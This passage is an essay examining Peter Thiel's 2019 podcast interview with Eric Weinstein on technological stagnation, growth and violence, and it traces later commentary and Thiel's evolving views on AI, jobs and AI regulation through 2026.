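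Yang's payment would have cost roughly $3 trillion a year for 250 million adults, or about 14 percent of American output in 2019, so Thiel had reason to worry about paying for it without growth. But waiting for growth would also do harm, since workers can lose their jobs years before any gain is visible in national statistics. Retraining or temporary wage support for those workers would cost far less than paying everyone, so it wouldn't have to wait for a boom.

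### Growth, rivalry and violence

Thiel wants growth mainly because he thinks it keeps the peace. Legislators trade favors, he said, and as long as the economy is growing they can give something to everybody. When growth stops, one group can gain only at another's expense, and the bargaining breaks down. He pointed out that parliamentary government developed during 200 to 250 years of rapid growth. Without growth, he expected more violence by states against their citizens and more wars, or else some "deformed" way of pacifying people, such as having everyone smoke marijuana all day.

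His historical example was the 1930s, when growth stopped and political systems "became fascist or communist". This example is awkward for him because he had said earlier in the episode that technology advanced quickly in that decade. If so, technological progress did not keep the peace, and the damage came from the collapse of incomes and jobs. Britain, Sweden and the United States remained democracies through the Depression, and the First World War followed decades of strong growth. More recently, the American rate of violent crime fell by about half between 1991 and 2019, during the long stagnation Thiel describes. None of this refutes him, because American growth slowed in that period but did not stop. It does suggest that a slowdown of that size need not lead to violence.

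Thiel's belief that violence is always near comes from René Girard, a French thinker who taught him at Stanford. According to Girard's mimetic theory, people learn what to want by copying each other, much as children learn to speak by copying their parents. Two people who copy each other's desire for the same thing become rivals, and others copy the quarrel. As the conflict spreads, the group may unite against one person, whom it blames for everything. Killing or expelling this scapegoat restores peace for a while.

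Scapegoating works only if people don't understand what they are doing. Villagers who knew they were hunting a witch to calm themselves down would no longer believe in the witch. Thiel thinks modern people understand scapegoating too well for it to work reliably. They have therefore lost a cruel but limited way of containing violence, while their weapons can now destroy far more.

Mimetic theory supports only part of Thiel's case for growth. It explains why people might turn on each other when there is less to go around, but it also implies that more wealth won't satisfy them. If people want things because their rivals want them, they will still fight over things that growth can't multiply, such as the presidency. Thiel granted that violence can continue during rapid growth, but called growth "our only chance".

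### Fear of AI and fear of stagnation

Late in the episode Thiel discussed people who would rather not speed up progress because it might be dangerous. He listed their fears as "the AI that's going to kill everybody", biological weapons and runaway nanotechnology, and said he didn't think "we should dismiss those fears completely". Weinstein thought the danger was that destructive technology would become cheap enough for people to use without a state behind them. Thiel worried more broadly about losing control over violence, for example through autonomous AI weapons that a state controls in theory but not quite in practice. Still, he said he was "more scared of the one where nothing happens", and he felt that a stagnant world "ultimately goes straight to apocalypse".

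Thiel ranked stagnation as a greater danger than AI but didn't say how large either danger was. Someone who thought that stagnation had a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and AI a 20 percent chance would agree with his ranking and still have good reason to work on AI safety.

The ranking also needs more support. Thiel conceded that much past scientific progress went into better weapons. Growth may therefore give people less reason to fight but deadlier weapons to fight with, and he offered no evidence that the calming effect is stronger. Extinction would also be permanent, while a country can recover from decades of slow growth.

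A society can also develop different technologies at different speeds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Thiel could hardly call this impossible in principle, since he argues that computing advanced quickly for fifty years while other fields advanced slowly.

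### AI, productivity and jobs since 2020

Thiel allowed in 2019 that automation might be "just around the corner". AI can now do far more than it could then, including original mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That month its AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption, used in many other results, about how hard certain logic problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859.

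These results weaken the nature explanation of stagnation, at least in mathematics, because there were still proofs to find for some problems that experts had worked on for decades without success. They are much weaker evidence about the world of atoms, and like Weinstein's quarks, they may have no industrial use for a long time. Protein design is closer to Thiel's concerns. According to UA.News, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, and about 11 percent of the designs attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests. Attaching to a target is an early step towards a medicine, and years of trials usually follow.

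The economic effects are much smaller so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew roughly 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and 2025. That is faster than the 1.4 percent of the previous business cycle but well below the postwar rate, and part of the improvement came before many companies used generative AI.

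Thiel's arithmetic helps explain how AI can be so capable yet change economy-wide productivity so little. Suppose some kind of work takes up 2 percent of all hours, and AI halves the time it needs. The economy saves 1 percent of its hours, so output per hour rises by about 1 percent, or 0.2 percentage points a year if spread over five years. But American productivity growth didn't pick up until 1995, long after computers had become common in offices, so a few years of weak figures are poor evidence about AI's eventual effect.

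The clearest sign of lost work is in call centers. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that contact centers and similar firms in the Philippines had added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

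American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Goldman Sachs. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. So Weinstein was right that software would take over some work without matching people at everything, although much of that software is general-purpose rather than the narrow kind he described. Thiel has been right so far that the national figures would show little automation.

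### What Thiel has said since

In February 2024, Thiel still thought that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously", as he told Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024). But he wanted to add a totalitarian world government to the list of existential risks, and found it "at least as scary as the others". He had also become more willing to believe that AI would replace workers. Fortune's *Peter Thiel previously warned AI is a bigger threat to tech roles* (2026) reports that he told Cowen AI threatened technical jobs more than creative thinkers. Developments in mathematics in 2026 fit that view, and students seem to share the worry. Computing was the one engineering field Thiel had thought worth entering in the 1980s, and undergraduate enrollment in American computing programs fell by more than 12 percent in the fall of 2026.

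In 2019 Thiel said that stagnation leads to apocalypse. In an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he said that it may instead have been "partially protective", because a world that had kept accelerating, with hypersonic weapons and small nuclear reactors, might have blown itself up. Ben Pace partly transcribed the interview in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024).

He also told Rogan that AI's critics were "winning the arguments" and that governments would regulate or outlaw it. He was right about public opinion. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The rules have been milder than he predicted. California and New York, for instance, make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but have not banned the technology.

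Thiel's expectations for AI's economic effect stayed moderate. In Interesting Times' *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2025), he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that AI was probably on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps 1 percent a year to growth. In December 2025, he said in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) that AI was probably more a substitute for human labor than a complement to it, and that a few companies might capture most of the returns. Even so, he said that if there were no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

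Thiel added that AI would "have a zero sum feel to a lot of people". That is a problem for his argument about violence, which depends on growth benefiting everybody. If most of the gains go to a few companies while other people lose their jobs, AI could raise GDP and still produce the politics he fears.

Thiel still held the stagnation thesis in 2026. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he said that progress should show up as higher productivity and incomes, "which we have not seen", and again gave waiters and kindergarten teachers as examples of jobs that had hardly changed.

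His tone about AI safety has changed much more. Pace notes that Thiel was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Thiel also spoke, Pace says, at the first summit of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has backed much AI safety work. By 2026 he was attacking those who wanted to slow AI down. Walters (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that at the end of June Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab* that Thiel rejected any pause and called the movement behind the AI company Anthropic cult-like.

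Thiel set out the religious version of this view in a series of private lectures on the Antichrist, the false savior of Christian prophecy. He expects this figure to gain power by promising safety from catastrophe. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale quotes him telling Douthat that people's usual political answer to existential risks is "one-world governance". *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Thiel said in Nashville in the fall of 2026 that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Tuddenham also reports that critics complain Thiel's Antichrist looks a lot like the people who want to regulate his businesses.

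Thiel does not deny the danger of catastrophe. *Vance’s Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are ‘Sleepwalking Into Armageddon’* (Buchanan, 2026) quotes him saying in a lecture recording that "we're all scared to death" of a third world war, and that this fear pushes people towards "peace at any price". He objects to the remedy, but even if the remedy is dangerous, the danger of catastrophe is no smaller.

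The argument also depends on regulation leading to world government, but Thiel's own account of nuclear power suggests that it need not. He told Rogan that nuclear technology seemed to require either a double standard, with reactors only for some countries, or a world government to police it. No world government emerged, but governments regulated reactors so heavily that new ones became too expensive to build, which Thiel regards as a disaster for energy.

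## How did listeners respond?

Two days after the release, Weinstein said he and his producers were "blown away" by the reaction. They had several more interviews ready, but a producer asked him to instead record an unscripted talk about the show, which is transcribed in The Portal Wiki's *What is The Portal?* (2019). He gave no audience figures. The video of the Thiel interview only reached YouTube that day, so he was probably reacting mostly to people who had heard the audio.

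A friend had offered to fund the podcast so that it wouldn't need advertising. Weinstein declined, at least at first, because few podcasters have such a patron and he wanted to solve a problem they all faced. He hoped to find "riskvertisers", sponsors who would stay with a show when somebody said something controversial but responsible.

Thiel would have drawn some of this interest on any show. In August 2019, Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that when Thiel gives a talk with new material, people discuss it more than anyone else's. He wasn't writing about the episode, and he admitted to being biased, since Thiel's foundation supports Cowen's grant program. The blogger Jake Seliger recommended the episode for Thiel's comments on economics, malaise and, "surprisingly, violence".

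### The LessWrong transcript

Ben Pace published an edited transcript in five parts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. He was surprised to hear ideas about academic stagnation that people on the forum had already discussed, and he found no good transcript for them to quote. He paid a company for a rough draft and edited it in his spare time, cutting crosstalk, false starts and 48 of Thiel's 208 uses of "you know."

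The Portal Wiki's transcript appears to derive from Pace's. It includes a bracketed note from "Ben" where Thiel said that our kind of government can't work in "a period of long growth", though he evidently meant a long period without growth. People who quote the wiki are therefore probably quoting words that Pace lightly tidied.

Pace commented under the last part, *Stories About Progress*, that he had gone back most often to a passage on excitement and nihilism. In it, Weinstein asked how a society could wake up gracefully after its institutions had betrayed it. Thiel didn't know, but he warned that people who hear that every path is blocked may "just sit down where they are". Pace applied this to acquaintances who had the skills to make something good but whose political activity consisted of telling others how bad things were.

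Pace described Thiel's suggestion that scientific progress had motivated people because it served war as "a bit like a punch to the gut". The sections on academia felt to him like "someone else re-deriving the same theorems as me". That explains why the episode appealed to him, but it adds little evidence that the shared conclusions are true. LessWrong was also a friendly audience, since several Thiel Fellows came from the circles around it, as Pace noted in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. Pace hadn't made up his mind about the central claim that growth stopped in 1973 and that lying about it caused today's dysfunction.

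Some commenters thanked Pace, but one found most of the episode "meh". This listener was put off by two outsiders criticizing academia so heavily, and by Weinstein's claim to have a unified theory of physics. But the commenter called the part on Girard the biggest takeaway of the podcast. It gave them a new way to understand Thiel's business book *Zero to One* and his investment in Facebook, because people busy copying their neighbors' desires overlook opportunities that nobody else is pursuing.

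Another commenter recalled the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that technologies with very broad uses, such as electricity, take a long time to affect productivity. If so, weak productivity figures in 2019 could mean that the gains from computing were still to come. The commenter added that this doesn't fully answer Thiel and Weinstein's complaint, which was about a lack of new breakthroughs that are easy to profit from.

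A third commenter responded to Thiel's remark that a computer scientist who admits to other interests seems unserious. The commenter wrote that software employers expect applicants to program in their free time too, preferably on something close to the job, and then to stop once hired. Thiel had described software as a field where people could get work just by being good at coding, but if the commenter is right, employers there have replaced one test of conformity with another.

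### Kling's annotated essay

The economist Arnold Kling, in *Essay backup*, went through the episode theme by theme and gave his opinion of each. He answered Weinstein's missing-screens test from his own experience. He thought cars had become much better since 1975, when he bought his first, a Ford Pinto. He also said that food at home is better and easier to prepare, restaurants offer more choice, and buying foreign goods and traveling are easier. He said he would be "bored out of [his] mind" with the entertainment of the 1970s.

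Thiel and Weinstein could answer part of this. They had already made an exception for computers, which did much to make it easier to book a room abroad or find something to watch. Foreign goods and more varied food owe a lot to trade as well as invention. And Thiel's claim is that progress slowed, so a list of things that improved after 1973 doesn't refute it unless they improved as fast as similar things had before. But Weinstein had gone further and said that, without the screens, there "aren't that many clues" that it isn't 1973, and Kling found many in the kitchen and the garage.

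Thiel had described a "narrow cone of progress" around computing. Kling instead saw "a narrow cone of stagnation, centered on housing, education, and health care". He blamed governments for subsidizing demand in these sectors while restricting supply. Student loans, for instance, help more people pay for college, but if colleges add few places, much of the money goes into higher tuition.

Thiel would accept much of this. He complained to Weinstein about "super strict zoning laws" that push up house prices because older owners treat their homes as a retirement fund, and he wanted to loosen them even though those owners would lose money. He also thought that biology was overregulated and that colleges should share the cost of bad student loans. The two disagree about how far the stagnation extends. Kling's three sectors make up more than a third of the American economy, so his cone isn't very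 narrow. It also leaves out energy and aviation, where Thiel finds some of his best examples.

Kling's doubt that growth depends on great discoveries is harder to answer. He thinks most growth comes from small improvements and the gradual spread of existing technology. He suspects that nature is the obstacle in science, because biological systems are so complex, but he considers slow economic growth man-made. If he is right, weak productivity growth may only mean that businesses are slow to use what scientists already know. Thiel and Weinstein did not address this possibility. However, Kling overstates how steady growth has been over the past 150 years, since it slowed after 1973.

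He also sensed "a sort of super-elitism" in the way they talked about science. He understood them to be saying that too many people do PhDs and that a few superstars should have free rein. He took Thiel's remark that the Thiel Fellowship can't be scaled up to mean that Thiel only wants superstars, and thought Thiel saw ordinary graduate students as expendable.

This fits Weinstein better than Thiel. Weinstein said that talent follows power laws, meaning that a few outliers account for most of the total, and that a small number of people do a "fantastic amount" of the innovation. Thiel wasn't convinced that this holds in every field. He pointed to farmers on the nineteenth-century frontier, who differed in skill but all started, he said, with 140 acres. (The Homestead Act of 1862 offered 160, and not everyone got land.) He wanted a society with great mathematicians and concert pianists, but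 thought it unhealthy for every parent to believe their child must become one. The reason he gave for not expanding the fellowship was that its prestige depends on its being hard to get.

The charge against Thiel is still partly fair. He said he wanted the gates to academic training "to be very tight", and he joked that graduate students had poor dating prospects and would probably have a breakdown. He did say that the students *feel* expendable, which is a criticism of how universities treat them. But neither he nor Weinstein gave much credit to ordinary researchers. A reader of Kling's blog made this point, arguing that people in research and development departments, many without PhDs, are the ones who actually improve chips, batteries and materials. If most progress is incremental, as Kling believes, a country that trains far fewer scientists could lose much of that progress.

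The same reader questioned a claim by Girard that Thiel had repeated and Kling had summarized. Girard thought that Western intellectuals admired Stalin for his killings, which they took as a sign that he was building a new society, and that communism went out of fashion when he died in 1953. The reader asked whom this was supposed to describe. Weinstein had raised a similar doubt in the interview, saying that causes such as racial equality and birth control had drawn people in his own family to the far left. The dates are also evidence against Girard's claim, since many Western communists left their parties in 1956, after Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, which suggests that the violence repelled them.

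Kling found the discussion of political correctness less satisfying than he had hoped, but he agreed that dissent is difficult in his own field. He said his essays appeared in magazines and on Medium rather than in economics journals. He added the federal budget deficit to Thiel's list of problems that nobody wants to discuss. He expected Congress to fight over cuts instead of handouts once interest costs strained the budget, which would make a slow-growing country's politics uglier. The government has spent more on interest than on defense since 2024, though Congress has continued to borrow heavily.

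Kling ended by discussing the two men's politics. Thiel has the traditional conservative fear that civilization is fragile but little respect for the establishment, so his conservatism seemed "somewhat revolutionary" to Kling. Weinstein's progressivism seemed "somewhat archaic", a throwback to a left that championed free speech and economic dynamism.

### Catastrophic risk and the chance of war

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thiel on GCRs*, directed readers to the passage on global catastrophic risks, dangers that could kill or ruin a large part of humanity. According to the post, Thiel thinks catastrophic political violence is much more likely than AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The transcript doesn't support this, because Thiel only said which danger scared him more, and he may have thought it would be worse rather than more likely. The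 autonomous weapons he mentioned could also involve both political violence and an AI failure.

One commenter replied that growth probably wasn't stagnating and only looked that way because of catch-up growth, the rapid growth of places that adopt technology others already have. That could explain why Japan and Western Europe slowed after their postwar booms, but it works less well for the United States, which was already the technological leader. Another suggestion was that lower interest rates would tighten the labor market and raise wages, giving companies more reason to invest in labor-saving technology. Thiel had already observed that very low unemployment wasn't having this effect.

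The replies on war were more useful. One commenter was surprised that effective altruists had paid so little attention to whether the risk of war has really fallen or is only in a lull. Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the movement, had examined Steven Pinker's argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has declined over history. He thought Pinker was broadly right, but that a higher risk of extreme events, such as world wars and murderous regimes, had offset much of the decline in everyday violence.

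When a few enormous events cause most of the deaths, a long peace is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a war on the scale of the Second World War has a 1 percent chance of starting each year. The chance of getting from 1945 to 2019 without one is then 0.99 to the 74th power, or about 48 percent. Thiel therefore has good reason to worry about violence even while crime is falling, but this doesn't show that faster growth would reduce the danger. The commenter instead proposed preventing war as a cause in its own right, which would connect work on AI, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

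### Ricón's notes

The forum thread also linked to notes by the blogger José Luis Ricón and to a Hacker News discussion, where several people were skeptical of Thiel. Thiel had spoken at the National Conservatism conference the same week, and Ricón covered both appearances in Nintil's *Links 28*. He thought the podcast was "way, way better" than the speech. He praised Weinstein's interviewing and liked that the two men allowed that some fields might be harder than others.

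Ricón offered his own explanation for why progress has been faster in bits than in atoms. A software company can start small with almost no fixed costs, unlike an aircraft manufacturer. Physics also constrains software less. A computer can sort a long list almost instantly, but sorting the same number of physical objects means moving each one. Software would therefore probably have advanced faster even if governments had regulated it as heavily as physical industries. This weakens Thiel's cultural explanation, since he treats light regulation as an important reason for computing's success.

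But Ricón didn't think the distinction was the key to progress. Some programs have become slower and more bloated because faster chips let programmers be lazy, while solar panels and gene sequencing have improved greatly. Planes fly no faster than they used to, but he said the cost of flying had fallen 50 percent since the 1980s, partly because of better fuel efficiency. Whether aviation seems to have stagnated therefore depends on whether it is measured by speed or cost.

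He also wanted Thiel to explain how political correctness slows innovation. He thought taboos about race and gender might harm the social sciences, but he couldn't see much effect on engineering. He found a broader version of the argument more convincing, in which people refuse to question expensive institutions. His examples were proposals to spend less on health care, education and particle physics, which he said had run into "a wall of hurt feelings". If the critics who made these proposals are right, the money could do more good elsewhere. This version is also easier to test, because researchers can measure what the spending achieves.

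### The press and later writers

Mainstream coverage of the episode seems to have been thin. Anna Wiener's *New Yorker* article on Thiel's following, *What Is It About Peter Thiel?* (2021), mentions an interview he gave to the Hoover Institution in 2019, but not the one with Weinstein. Since its release, the episode has mostly served as a source for people who already follow Thiel, and at least one online list of his speeches and interviews includes Pace's transcript.

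Wiener suggests that admirers read Thiel so closely because his arguments are sometimes "indeterminate", which leaves them plenty to decode, though she adds that people may listen simply because he is rich. The forum post on catastrophic risk fits her first explanation, since its writer turned a vague statement of fear into a definite claim about likelihood.

The technology writer Daniel Miessler criticized the podcast in general in *The Frustrating Potential of Eric Weinstein and The Portal* (2019), complaining that Weinstein was imprecise and wouldn't let his guest's points land. He was writing in November about a different episode, with Sam Harris, which annoyed him so much that he switched it off three times. Harris had resisted Weinstein's view that elites sold out the lower class, which Miessler found close to a conspiracy theory. Thiel shared more of Weinstein's outlook, but he too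 was cautious when Weinstein blamed baby boomers for burdening their own children with student debt. He said he didn't want to "impute too much intentionality" to it, and Weinstein agreed.
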